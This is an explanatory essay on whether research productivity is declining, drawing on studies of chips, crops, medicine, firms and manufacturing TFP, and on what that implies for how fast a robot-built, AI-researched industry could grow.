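# Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find in Manufacturing and Robotics?

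## Research productivity and the growth of automated industry

Economists who study long-run growth treat better technology as a product of research. In their accounting, the yearly percentage improvement in a technology equals the number of researchers working on it multiplied by their average contribution. For many technologies, the number of researchers has risen for decades while the rate of improvement has stayed about the same, so each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) assembled the best-known evidence for this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* In their leading case, doubling computer chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

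The finding is relevant to the more speculative question of how fast an industry would grow if robots built the robots and artificial intelligence (AI) did most of the research. If each improvement in the design of robots and factories requires more research than the one before, growth in such an industry might accelerate less than its proponents expect, stop accelerating, or slow down.

### Measuring research

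*Research effort* is research and development (R&D) spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. It is the number of researchers the money could hire if none of it went to equipment and materials. A machine-tool maker that spends $100 million when a skilled worker costs $100,000 a year has a research effort of 1,000. If its spending quadruples to $400 million over fourteen years while the wage doubles to $200,000, its research effort doubles to 2,000.

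Wages rise as technology improves, so the same research team costs more each year even after inflation. If spending were corrected only for inflation, that increase would be counted as extra research, and researchers would seem to be getting less productive even where their work had not changed. Dividing spending by wages avoids this. It also roughly adjusts for talent, because a firm that runs out of first-rate candidates and hires cheaper ones adds less to its measured research effort.

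*Research productivity* is the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. Suppose the toolmaker's machines improved by 5% a year at both the start and the end of the fourteen years, but this took a thousand researchers at the start and two thousand at the end. Research productivity would have halved, which a customer could not tell from the machines alone.

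A machine whose output grows 5% a year doubles it in about fourteen years, say from 100 parts an hour to 200. A 5% improvement then adds 10 parts an hour instead of 5. If achieving it takes twice as many researchers, each researcher adds as many parts as before but only half as much percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Research productivity falls in this sense when a fixed number of researchers can no longer sustain a fixed percentage growth rate, even if ideas are not running out. Many growth models had assumed that they could, and in those models a permanent increase in research makes growth permanently faster.

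Two obstacles can keep progress from rising in proportion to the number of researchers. One is that people working at the same time duplicate each other's experiments or wait for the same result. The *parallel-work exponent*, λ (lambda), measures how strongly the rate of progress responds to the number of researchers working at once. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress; at λ = 0.75, it raises the rate by about 68%.

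The other obstacle grows as a technology develops. Engineers tend to make the easier improvements first, so the remaining ones take more work. Economists call this *fishing out*. The *difficulty exponent*, β (beta), measures how fast further percentage improvements get harder as the technology level rises. If β is 0, past progress has no effect on this difficulty. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology level halves the percentage improvement a given team can achieve in a year, and if β is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter.

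The *idea production function* puts the two together. With A for the technology level (how much output a given stock of inputs yields) and S for research effort:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × S^λ

In the toolmaker's case, A doubled over the fourteen years, and S also had to double to hold the rate at 5%. If λ is 1, β must also be 1. If the firm had needed four times the research effort, β would have been 2. In general, steady growth in A requires S to grow β/λ times as fast as A. The inverse ratio, λ/β, is called the *returns to research*, or r. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort on a steady growth path.

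With β = 1 and research effort fixed at 1,000, the same equation implies that the output of the toolmaker's machines rises by 5 parts an hour each year. That is 5% growth when the machines make 100 parts an hour, 2.5% at 200, and 1.25% at 400, so the first doubling takes twenty years and the second takes forty. Percentage growth keeps falling, but the equation sets no ceiling on A, and β does not measure any limit that physics might impose.

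The exponent λ is the less settled of the two. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 for their main results and note that economists have reached no consensus on its value. A lower value would shrink the measured decline in research productivity without reversing it. They expect λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run, because a laboratory that doubles its staff in one year will duplicate more work than one that grows gradually. Their data come from gradual expansions, whereas a large AI workforce could arrive much more suddenly.

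### The industrial explosion hypothesis

The fullest recent account of an accelerating robot industry is *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Hadshar propose that once AI can replace human labour, robot factories could build more and better robot factories, which would do the same in turn. They call the paper a "rough research note", shared for feedback, and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

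They expect this process to begin after AI has already accelerated its own development, because physical work covers a wider range of tasks than office work and data about it cost more to gather. At first AI would direct human workers, which they guess could give a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Robots would then take over the physical work, and self-reinforcing growth would begin. This growth would come from a network of factories and many kinds of machine that together make everything in the network, rather than from a single robot copying itself. Much later, machines might build at the scale of atoms.

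The natural measure of how fast such a network grows is its *doubling time*, which is how long its stock of robots and other productive machines takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's robot population most recently took six years to double. Using two methods, they estimate that fully automated industry would initially have a doubling time of about one year, given today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to run it.

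One way to estimate how quickly industry could reproduce itself is to divide the value of its factories by the value they add each year. If a plant worth $1 billion adds $0.5 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new plant, it reproduces itself in two years. For American manufacturing in 2022, the note gives value added of $2.6 billion and physical capital of $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), an official table of Commerce Department data, puts manufacturing value added that year at $2,684.5 billion. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, a series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows $33.7 trillion of private non-residential assets across all industries. Manufacturing could plausibly hold a sixth of that, but not as little as $5.4 billion. The error doesn't affect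 the resulting estimate of about two years, because the same factor of a thousand cancels out of the ratio.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their estimate of the doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which they consider a small correction. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. Finally, they suppose that highly capable AI management would get two to four times as much output from the same equipment, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

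So the two-year figure comes from data, but shortening it to one year is a judgement. The ratio is also only a rough guide to doubling time. If every new machine immediately began making others, a payback time of two years would mean a doubling time of about 1.4 years, because growth compounds. But the calculation also makes several simplifications that understate the doubling time. Machines wear out, and replacing them takes part of the output. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, whose capital would have to double too. And the calculation assumes that all value added becomes new capital, whereas at present only a small fraction does.

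The other route is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar imagine robots that match people at every physical task and cost what robots cost today. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night would do three times as much, and AI direction might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost about $100,000 to produce (they cite a range of $30,000 to $150,000), it would earn that back in five months.

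They regard five months as too optimistic. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will last for perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, new factories have to be built at the same pace, and the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold. Building them in weeks instead of the usual one or two years would add further costs. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI labour might halve it, to about a year.

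They reasonably give this second method less weight, since it values robot labour at a wage that a large increase in robots would change. The agreement between the two methods is also weaker support than it seems, because both reach one year only after a generous allowance for AI. The note's main text gives the result as "the order of a year", while its appendix concludes with "a few years", so one year is better treated as a rough starting point. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that yearly robot production currently doubles about every three years on average across robot types, though yearly production is a different quantity from the stock.

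### Why technology matters to the doubling time

For robots, the technology level A is the number of new robots that one robot and its share of a factory can make in a year. Suppose A is 0.7 and each new robot starts work immediately. A thousand robots then become about two thousand after a year and four thousand after two. The second doubling takes as long as the first because, although twice as many robots must be built, there are twice as many robots to build them. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by A, so it stays fixed as long as A does, regardless of how many robots there are.

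If a better design makes robots twice as easy to make, A rises to 1.4 and the doubling time falls to six months. Even at a fixed A, one doubling a year multiplies the stock about a thousandfold in a decade. But in the hypothesis, an explosion means growth whose rate keeps rising, which depends on continued improvement in A. The pace of that improvement depends on research productivity. Davidson and Hadshar use past rates of improvement in other industries to guess how many robot doublings it would take to double A, and a high β would make that number larger.

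The constant doubling time at fixed technology also assumes that nothing else runs short. Davidson and Hadshar set resource limits aside for simplicity, and argue that economies have historically found substitutes for scarce materials before shortages could cap growth. Several commenters on *The industrial explosion*, a version of the note on the forum LessWrong, were unconvinced. One pointed out that a solar-powered factory must first collect enough energy to make the panels for its successor, which sets a minimum doubling time however good its robots are. Another replied that this minimum is a limit of current solar panels rather than of physics, since some plant species double within days on sunlight alone. On a shorter timescale, Epoch AI calculates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, currently caps humanoid production at roughly 500,000 a year,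 about thirty times present output. It expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond.

The claim that "ideas are getting harder to find" could mean any of three things for automated industry. The table gives an invented example of each, starting from a doubling time of twelve months.

| Outcome | First four doubling times (months) | Time to reach 16 times the stock | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
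| Doubling times shorten more slowly | 12, 9, 7, 6 | 34 months | still rising |
| Doubling times stop shortening | 12, 9, 9, 9 | 39 months | constant after the first doubling |
| Doubling times lengthen | 12, 9, 11, 15 | 47 months | falling after the second doubling |

Over the first few doublings the totals differ by about a year, and an observer with imperfect data might struggle to tell the cases apart, but later they diverge enormously. The cases also have different causes. Harder research can slow the rise of A, and if research stopped altogether, A would stay constant, which gives the second outcome. Harder research cannot cause the third outcome, because factories keep the designs they already have. Doubling times lengthen only if something outside the idea production function gets worse: ores become poorer, energy becomes scarcer, or the stock of machines grows so large that doubling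 it no longer doubles what it can build.

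## Research effort and progress in chips, crops and the whole economy

Measuring how quickly research gets harder as a technology advances requires decades of records on both progress and the research behind it. Bloom and colleagues chose computer chips, four crops and several areas of medicine, then compared the results with the American economy as a whole and with two large samples of firms. They also considered combustion engines, aircraft speed, the price of light, solar panels and genome sequencing, but could not measure the research behind them. Their list therefore leans towards established industries with good records.

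### Computer chips

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Since the 18-fold rise in research effort did not speed up progress, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. At that pace it halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep Moore's law going.

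Because the rate of progress is constant, the result depends entirely on how one counts research. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) start with the R&D spending of more than 35 multinational companies in Compustat, a database of company accounts, and fill a few gaps from annual reports. Many of these companies also did research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues use the fraction of each company's patents in the semiconductor class to estimate how much of its R&D to count. If a fifth of a conglomerate's patents concerned semiconductors, they count a fifth of its R&D.

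Their broad counts apply this adjustment only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, and include all spending by specialists such as Intel. Their narrow counts apply it to every company, and the choice between the two makes a considerable difference.

| Measure of progress | Research included | Fall in research productivity | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
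| | Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| | Narrow, less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| | Broad, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| | Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| TFP of chip manufacturing, 1975–2011 | Narrow, without equipment makers | 5-fold | 3.2% |
| | Broad, with equipment makers | 13-fold | 6.1% |

The figure for Intel is a poor guide to the industry because Intel was three years old in 1971, and most of the increase in its research reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company. The industry-wide counts are more informative but weakest for the 1970s. If they missed companies that later disappeared, they would understate early research effort and overstate its growth. Bloom and colleagues included older firms such as Fairchild to guard against this.

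The last two rows replace density with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The range here depends partly on whether one counts research by companies that make chipmaking equipment. One reason to leave it out is that these companies belong to a different industry. But if the price of a new machine does not fully reflect how much better it is, some of the benefit of their research shows up in the chip factory's productivity, which is a reason to include it. Research productivity falls under every count in the table, with industry-wide estimates of the decline ranging from about 3% to nearly 8% a year.

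### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the harvest per acre planted on American farms. They preferred this to output per farmer, which tractors and other equipment strongly affect, because it is closer to what seed research tries to improve. They smoothed the yearly figures because bad weather and pests can cut a harvest far more than good conditions can raise it. Yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

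The study counts public and private crop R&D in two ways. Version 1 includes only research on the plants themselves, such as cross-breeding, genetic modification and improving nutrient uptake. Version 2 adds research on crop protection, including herbicides and pesticides.

| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in research effort, version 1 | Research productivity, version 1 | Rise in research effort, version 2 | Research productivity, version 2 |
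|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | −9.9% a year | 5.3-fold | −6.2% a year |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | −7.3% a year | 7.3-fold | −4.4% a year |
| Cotton | 11-fold | −3.4% a year | 1.7-fold | +1.3% a year |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | −6.1% a year | 2.0-fold | −3.3% a year |

In version 1, research productivity in corn fell 52-fold. That is more than twice the factor by which research effort rose, because yield growth also dropped to less than half its earlier rate. Growth in wheat yields slowed by a similar factor, while growth in soybean yields rose slightly.

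Cotton is the one exception to the general decline in research productivity, and only when research effort includes crop protection. Growth in cotton yields almost tripled over the period, while effort on this broader count grew only 1.7-fold. On the narrower count, effort rose even more than yield growth, so research productivity fell.

Version 2 is arguably the better match for these yields, because a harvest depends on pest control as well as seed, but its data are weaker. Bloom and colleagues had no direct figures on how private crop-protection research was divided among the four crops, so they averaged three related measures. For public research, they joined two series and scaled the higher one down to fit, because the lower one was only about 60% of it in the year the series overlapped. These approximations could easily shift the estimate for a single crop, which is a good reason to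 be cautious about the cotton result.

Bloom and colleagues also argue that the result is unlikely to be due to farmers moving on to poorer land, where better seed would have maintained yields rather than raised them. The acreage of some of these crops has shrunk, and land quality would have had to deteriorate at an implausible and accelerating pace. The result also holds in state-level data.

### Medicine

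Life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage, so Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved and research effort by the number of scientific publications on a disease. Between 1968 and 2011, years saved per publication on heart disease fell about fivefold, or 25-fold if only publications that report clinical trials are counted. For new drugs, they divided yearly approvals by the research effort of pharmaceutical companies. This ratio fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

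The productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then began to fall. Bloom and colleagues infer that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. If so, the long decline in mature industries may be a poor guide to research productivity in the early years of a new one.

### The economy as a whole

For the American economy, progress is measured by TFP growth, averaged by decade. Research effort is measured by investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products (mostly R&D, but also software, books, music and films), deflated by the wages of college graduates. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. The growth in research effort accounts for a factor of 23 of that fall, and slower TFP growth for the remaining factor of less than 2.

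The decline in research productivity reversed slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered. Other ways of counting research give similar results. A headcount of American researchers closely tracks the spending measure, and Bloom and colleagues find a comparable or larger decline when they include researchers in other rich countries and in China and Russia.

New industries have not kept research across the economy as productive as it used to be. In principle they could have, because even if progress in each technology gets harder, people keep opening new lines of research, as they did when steam power gave way to electricity, then to combustion engines, semiconductors and gene editing. To test this, Bloom and colleagues take the extreme case in which no existing product ever improves and all growth comes from new products. If research productivity were constant, a constant number of researchers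 would then be enough for constant economic growth. In fact the number of researchers rose 23-fold while growth stayed level or slowed. These economy-wide figures already include whatever new product lines contributed.

Economy-wide figures alone cannot show that researchers have become less productive. As an economy grows, its researchers may spread out over more products, so the total number of researchers could rise sharply while the number working on each product, and their productivity, stayed the same. The studies of chips and crops avoid this problem because they measure research effort within a single line of technology. In those cases effort rose steeply, and progress did not speed up.

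Bloom and colleagues concede one possible exception to their argument. All the additional research might have gone into improving existing products, while a small, constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones at the same rate. They think this is unlikely because, as the economy grew, there would have been little reason not to expand the one kind of research whose productivity had not fallen.

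### Individual firms

Chips and crops could be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for listed American companies. They began with 15,128 firms in Compustat that had reported R&D spending since 1980. They measured a firm's "ideas" by the growth of its sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade. To enter the sample, a firm needed at least three yearly growth figures in a decade, positive average growth, and data for two consecutive decades. They left out 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis.

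Measured by sales, research productivity fell 3.9-fold across the 1,712 firms with two decades of data, 9.2-fold across the 469 with three, and 40-fold across the 149 with four. Results varied widely among firms. In the two-decade sample, research productivity rose at 22% of firms and stayed roughly constant at only 3%.

These results are weaker evidence than the case studies. Sales can grow because of a marketing campaign or a merger, and firms tend to grow more slowly as they age, regardless of their research. In the two-decade sample, research effort only doubled, so about half of the measured decline comes from slower sales growth. Excluding shrinking firms could also distort the result, though the three-decade decline is still 7.9-fold when Bloom and colleagues keep these firms and assign them growth of 1%.

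Bloom and colleagues also examined confidential Census data on about 1,300 manufacturing firms, including private companies and subsidiaries of foreign companies. They find that research productivity in these firms fell 2.2-fold, or 7.8% a year. The Census also records how many scientists and engineers each firm employs. Measuring research effort by this headcount, which requires no wage adjustment, gives a decline of 6.0% a year.

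### How robust is the decline?

The wage adjustment affects almost every other estimate. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less exceptional, and the average graduate wage would then understate the cost of hiring equally able researchers. Dividing research spending by too low a wage overstates the number of researchers. When Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth, the estimated decline in research productivity slows from 5.1% to 4.1% a year for the whole economy and from 6.8% to 5.8% for chips.

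Measurement error could overturn the finding only if official statistics understated growth by much more in later years than in earlier ones. If they understated it by the same amount every year, the trend would hardly change. For chip research to have stayed equally productive while effort rose 18-fold, progress would have had to become 18 times faster, reaching growth of more than 600% a year by 2014.

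An OECD essay reviewing the debate finds considerable agreement that constant research effort has not produced constant percentage growth. The dispute is over what this means. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, object to treating percentage growth as a count of ideas. A study of company patents, presented in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), finds more patents per unit of R&D.

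### Calculating the difficulty exponent

A yearly decline in research productivity does not by itself show how fast a technology gets harder to improve. For that, one has to compare the decline with the progress made in the meantime. If λ is 1, dividing both sides of the idea production function by research effort gives:

research productivity = constant × A^(−β)

When A grows by 1%, research productivity therefore falls by about β%. It follows that:

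β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of A

β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, it is roughly 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity falls about 5% a year while total factor productivity (TFP) grows about 1.5%, so β is above 3. For corn, β is 9.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 7, using version 1 of the research count, and 4.5 using version 2. The firm-level estimates are mostly close to 1. For cotton, version 2 gives a β of −0.9, which would mean that cotton research got easier as yields rose.

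| Technology | β | Improvement in A by the time research productivity halves | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | about 32-fold | 5 |
| US economy | just above 3 | about 25% | 0.3 |
| Corn, version 2 | 4.5 | about 17% | 0.2 |
| Corn, version 1 | 7.2 | about 10% | 0.14 |

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β because their density grew so quickly. Research productivity in chips halves every ten years, but density doubles five times in the same period. In corn, research productivity halves as yields rise by a tenth.

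On a steady growth path, research productivity falls at the same rate that research effort rises, so the yearly decline reflects how quickly an industry adds researchers. If chip research had grown at the economy-wide rate of 4.3% a year instead of 6.8%, then with a β of 0.2, chip density would have grown about 22% a year and research productivity would have fallen only 4.3% a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept adding researchers because better chips are useful almost everywhere, which made the expense worthwhile.

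The same equation implies that if the research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, growth in chip density would have gradually slowed to about 9% a year by 2014. Density would still have risen roughly a thousandfold, compared with about three millionfold at the pace of Moore's law. Even a low β therefore greatly reduces progress over four decades, but does not come close to stopping it.

These values of r are not very sensitive to λ. If λ is 0.75, duplicated work accounts for some of the fall in research productivity, and β for chips drops to about 0.15. But r, which is λ divided by β, stays at about 5, because on a steady path it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

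They depend heavily on the choice of A, however. If engineers counted transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, the count would grow half as fast and β would double to 0.4, even though the research was the same. Bloom and colleagues get about 0.3 when they use the TFP of chip manufacturing as the measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) recounts that economists first used this equation for TFP and only later for particular technologies. A β for one measure does not carry over to another, so any estimate for robots would need a measure close to the number of new robots that a robot can make.

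### More recent trends

The chip series ends in 2014 and the crop series in 2009. If transistor density had kept doubling every two years with the same β, research effort would have had to more than double between 2014 and 2026, to about 40 times its 1971 level. Slower growth in density would have required less effort. The published estimates do not show which happened, and they do not cover the cost of a transistor.

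Transistor density may overstate the industry's progress. The blog Nintil points out that the number of transistors is the most favourable version of Moore's law, and that improvement on other measures, such as single-thread processor speed or computations per dollar, had already slowed. Since research productivity falls even on the favourable measure, it would fall further on these.

The economist Petra Moser cites estimates that growth in the yields of major American crops slowed from 1.81% a year between 1936 and 1990 to 1.17% a year from 1990 to 2009. Growth in overall farm productivity also slowed, from 2.46% a year in the 1970s to 1.25% in the 1990s and 1.03% from 2000 to 2007, according to *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth*. This fits a high β, under which growth slows unless research expands quickly, but the data don't cover almost two decades of more recent harvests.

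### Why research gets harder

The simplest explanation is "fishing out", which means that researchers made the easier improvements first. The technology itself then becomes harder to improve, no matter who tries.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation in 2009, the growing *burden of knowledge*. Before researchers can add to a field, they have to learn what others have found, and there is more to learn every year. Jones found that inventors were older when they first obtained a patent and that research teams had grown. Longer training leaves fewer years for research. Specialists who each master a smaller part of a field also need more colleagues to complete a project, and the additional salaries raise measured research effort.

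AI systems that do research might avoid much of this burden. Training one is expensive, but its developers can then make as many copies as their computers can run, all starting with the same knowledge. A single system might also combine expertise in metallurgy, electronics and control engineering that would otherwise require a team. These systems would not avoid the burden entirely, because some knowledge is not written down, such as a machinist's feel for when a tool is about to fail.

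Copying does not prevent fishing out. If each remaining improvement to a gearbox requires a thousand trials, an AI system has to run them too. It could finish them sooner, or notice possibilities that people had missed, but the remaining problems would still be harder after each success.

How much AI would gain therefore depends on how much of β comes from each cause. The estimates above cannot separate the two, because both make research less productive as technology advances. If, for illustration, half of the economy's β of about 3 came from the burden of knowledge, AI researchers free of that burden would face a β of 1.5. Each doubling of their effort would then yield twice as many doublings of technology as it would at a β of 3.

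Some of the decline in research productivity may be unrelated to the level of technology. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) mentions two possible causes that Bloom and colleagues raise: companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and publicly funded research has shrunk as a share of GDP. To the extent that such changes contributed to the decline, the historical figures overstate β for both human and AI researchers.

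## What is known about research and progress in factories and robots

Chip density and crop yields are distant proxies for progress in the machinery that would make up an automated industry. Records of manufacturing companies and official productivity statistics for manufacturing industries are closer proxies. Data on robots themselves would be the best guide, but the most detailed recent figures track how many robots factories make rather than how quickly the robots improve.

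### Firms in Germany and China

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied Bloom and colleagues' calculation for American firms to firms in Germany and China. Their German data come from a yearly innovation survey of 64,902 firms, which covers all of manufacturing and much of farming and services. Half have 31 employees or fewer. The Chinese data cover 3,947 companies listed on the country's stock exchanges, about two-thirds of them manufacturers. These companies are much larger, with a median of 1,775 employees.

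Boeing and Hünermund compared consecutive decades and used Bloom and colleagues' criteria for including firms, which left only a small fraction of them.

| Country and period | Measure of growth | Firms | Research effort, per year | Research productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1992–2017 | Sales | 1,121 | +3.8% | −7.8% |
| | Employment | 1,317 | +2.8% | −7.0% |
| | Sales per worker | 966 | +1.5% | −2.4% |
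| | Sales of new products | 230 | +4.9% | −3.7% |
| China, 2001–2019 | Sales | 516 | +21.4% | −27.3% |
| | Employment | 332 | +24.0% | −15.4% |
| | Sales per worker | 480 | +21.0% | −23.1% |
| | Market value | 601 | +21.2% | −29.3% |

In the German results, research productivity falls by an average of 5.2% a year, which halves it about every thirteen years. That is almost exactly the rate Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy. But the four measures are not equally informative. About half of the 7.8% decline measured by sales comes from slower sales growth, which could reflect weak demand. Sales of new products are closer to what research produces. Their growth seems to have sped up slightly, but by much less than research effort did. The 3.7% decline on this measure may therefore be the best of the four estimates, although it rests on only 230 firms.

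Boeing and Hünermund give more weight to firms with more researchers. The German decline looks smaller without the weights, so they infer that large companies with generous research budgets drive most of it. Nintil noticed a similar pattern in chips. Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors then improved much faster. Part of a measured decline may come from a few big spenders becoming less efficient. However, AMD was catching up, which is usually easier than leading.

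The Chinese firms are the closest example here to an industry that expands its research very quickly. Their research effort grew 22% a year, doubling about every three and a half years. Growth did not speed up to match, and research productivity fell by an average of 24% a year. Duplicated work could explain part of the fall if λ is well below 1 when research expands this fast.

But China was also catching up with richer countries for much of this period, and gains from adopting foreign technology shrink as the gap closes. Boeing and Hünermund find that the decline slowed to 7.3% a year between 2010–14 and 2015–19. In the OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, a later essay on the same data, they suggest that Chinese firms had by then moved from imitation towards original research.

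The essay also describes two weaknesses of firm-level data. A company can grow by taking customers from a competitor, which makes its research look more productive than it was for the industry as a whole. A company can also benefit from other companies' discoveries, so if these spillovers shrank, its research would seem to become less productive even if its own laboratory worked as well as before. These results also measure growth in sales or staff rather than in technology, so they cannot supply a β for machinery.

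### Japanese industries

In *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency*, Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) studied whole industries, which avoided the problem of competitors taking each other's customers. They divided TFP growth by research effort and compared 1996–2005 with 2006–2015, leaving out 2009 because the financial crisis sharply reduced TFP that year. As a second measure of progress, they used new patent applications as a share of existing patents. The table shows research productivity in the second decade as a multiple of its level in the first.

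| Japanese industry | Measured by TFP, without 2009 | Measured by patents |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Chemicals | 2.97 | 0.58 |
| Machinery | 2.71 | 0.40 |
| Transport equipment | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Machinery is the most relevant row, because it includes makers of industrial robots. Its research productivity almost tripled by one measure and fell by 60% by the other. (The two measures draw the boundaries of the industry slightly differently, but not by enough to explain such a gap.)

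Neither figure deserves much confidence. The number of patents depends on companies' legal strategies as well as their discoveries, and the TFP result depends heavily on a single year. With 2009 included, research productivity in Japanese manufacturing falls by 35% instead of rising by 41%. Excluding that year makes sense, because factories stood idle but no technical knowledge was lost. But keeping the recovery that followed probably overstates progress in the second decade. In the United States, for instance, manufacturing TFP fell 3.5% in 2009 and rose 3.9% in 2010, so dropping only the 2009 figure would count the rebound as new progress.

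Miyagawa and Ishikawa also ran a regression on yearly data for individual industries and found no statistically significant difference between the two decades. They write the opposite in their conclusion, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts both their abstract and their results.

They then compared five countries, this time including 2009. Research productivity in manufacturing fell by half in Germany, 56% in Britain, 77% in France and 94% in the United States. The American figure is so extreme partly because the data start in 2000, shortly before several years of unusually fast TFP growth.

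In *Declining R&D efficiency*, a later essay with data to 2018, Miyagawa reports a clearer decline for Japan. Manufacturing TFP grew 1.96% a year in 1995–2000, 1.80% in 2000–10 and 0.85% in 2010–18. Research effort rose by about 15% between the first and last of these periods, so research productivity fell by about 62%.

TFP rose by roughly 30% between the midpoints of those two periods. The two changes imply a β of about 3.7, slightly higher than the figure for the American economy. But most of the fall in research productivity comes from slower TFP growth rather than more research, and the calculation attributes the whole slowdown to research getting harder. Miyagawa points out that workers' skills and how companies are organised also affect TFP.

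The slowdown may have begun earlier. In *Is Japan's Innovative Capacity in Decline?*, Branstetter and Nakamura found that the research productivity of Japanese manufacturers grew more slowly in the 1990s. Some of the later decline may also have come from companies moving laboratories abroad. Miyagawa and Ishikawa cite a study by Ikeuchi and colleagues, who found that these moves lowered the efficiency of research nationally, while the laboratories that stayed were as efficient as before.

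### American manufacturing since 2010

In the United States, manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) rose by an average of about 1.5% a year from 1988 to 2007. From 2011 to 2024 it fell by about 0.2% a year, ending about 3% below its 2010 level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Manufacturing Sector* series.

The latest official figures show no recovery. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing fell 0.3% in 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, TFP fell 0.9% a year among makers of durable goods, which include machinery, and rose 0.7% a year among makers of non-durable goods such as food and chemicals. The more detailed figures, in the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Detailed Industries* (2026), lag by a year and show that TFP fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries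 in 2023.

Meanwhile, American manufacturers' spending on R&D rose 36%, from $274 billion in 2018 to $372 billion in 2022, according to Conor Gowder, writing for the non-profit organisation SSTI. If skilled wages rose 5% a year over the same period, research effort grew by about 12%. *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, a report by the government's science statistics agency, NCSES, puts manufacturers' R&D spending in 2023 at $394 billion. NCSES warns that figures from 2023 onwards are not fully comparable with earlier ones, because some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D.

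The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* series adjusts for inflation rather than wages. It shows manufacturers' R&D investment growing about 4% a year between 2020 and 2024, though it dipped slightly in 2024.

Dividing a negative TFP growth rate by research effort gives negative research productivity. No value of β can produce that, because harder research slows progress but doesn't reverse it. So at least part of the decline in TFP must have another cause.

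Underused capacity is one possible explanation for the fall in total factor productivity (TFP). The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists economies of scale, management and workers' skills among the factors besides technology that affect TFP. Between 2019 and 2024, manufacturers' output fell 0.8% a year while their capital grew 1.7% a year. When a plant runs at half capacity, its capital is still counted in full, so TFP falls even if every machine in the plant is better than the one it replaced.

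TFP may also miss much of what manufacturers' research achieves. Semiconductors (26%) and pharmaceuticals (18%) are among the industries that spend the most on research relative to sales, and much of that money goes into better products. A new drug raises TFP only if statisticians recognise the improvement when they adjust prices for quality, because it does not make the drug factory more efficient.

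In an industry where robots build robots, by contrast, the product is also the factory's equipment, so a better robot from one factory would raise output in the next. TFP in today's manufacturing therefore probably understates how much research could contribute to automated production.

The longer record is better, but growth was still slow. Between 1987 and 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew in 56 of the 86 industries, and in 48 of them it grew by between 0.1% and 1.0% a year. At 1% a year, TFP takes about seventy years to double. Output per hour grew fastest in a few industries, and in four that make computers and electronics, TFP growth was the main source of the increase.

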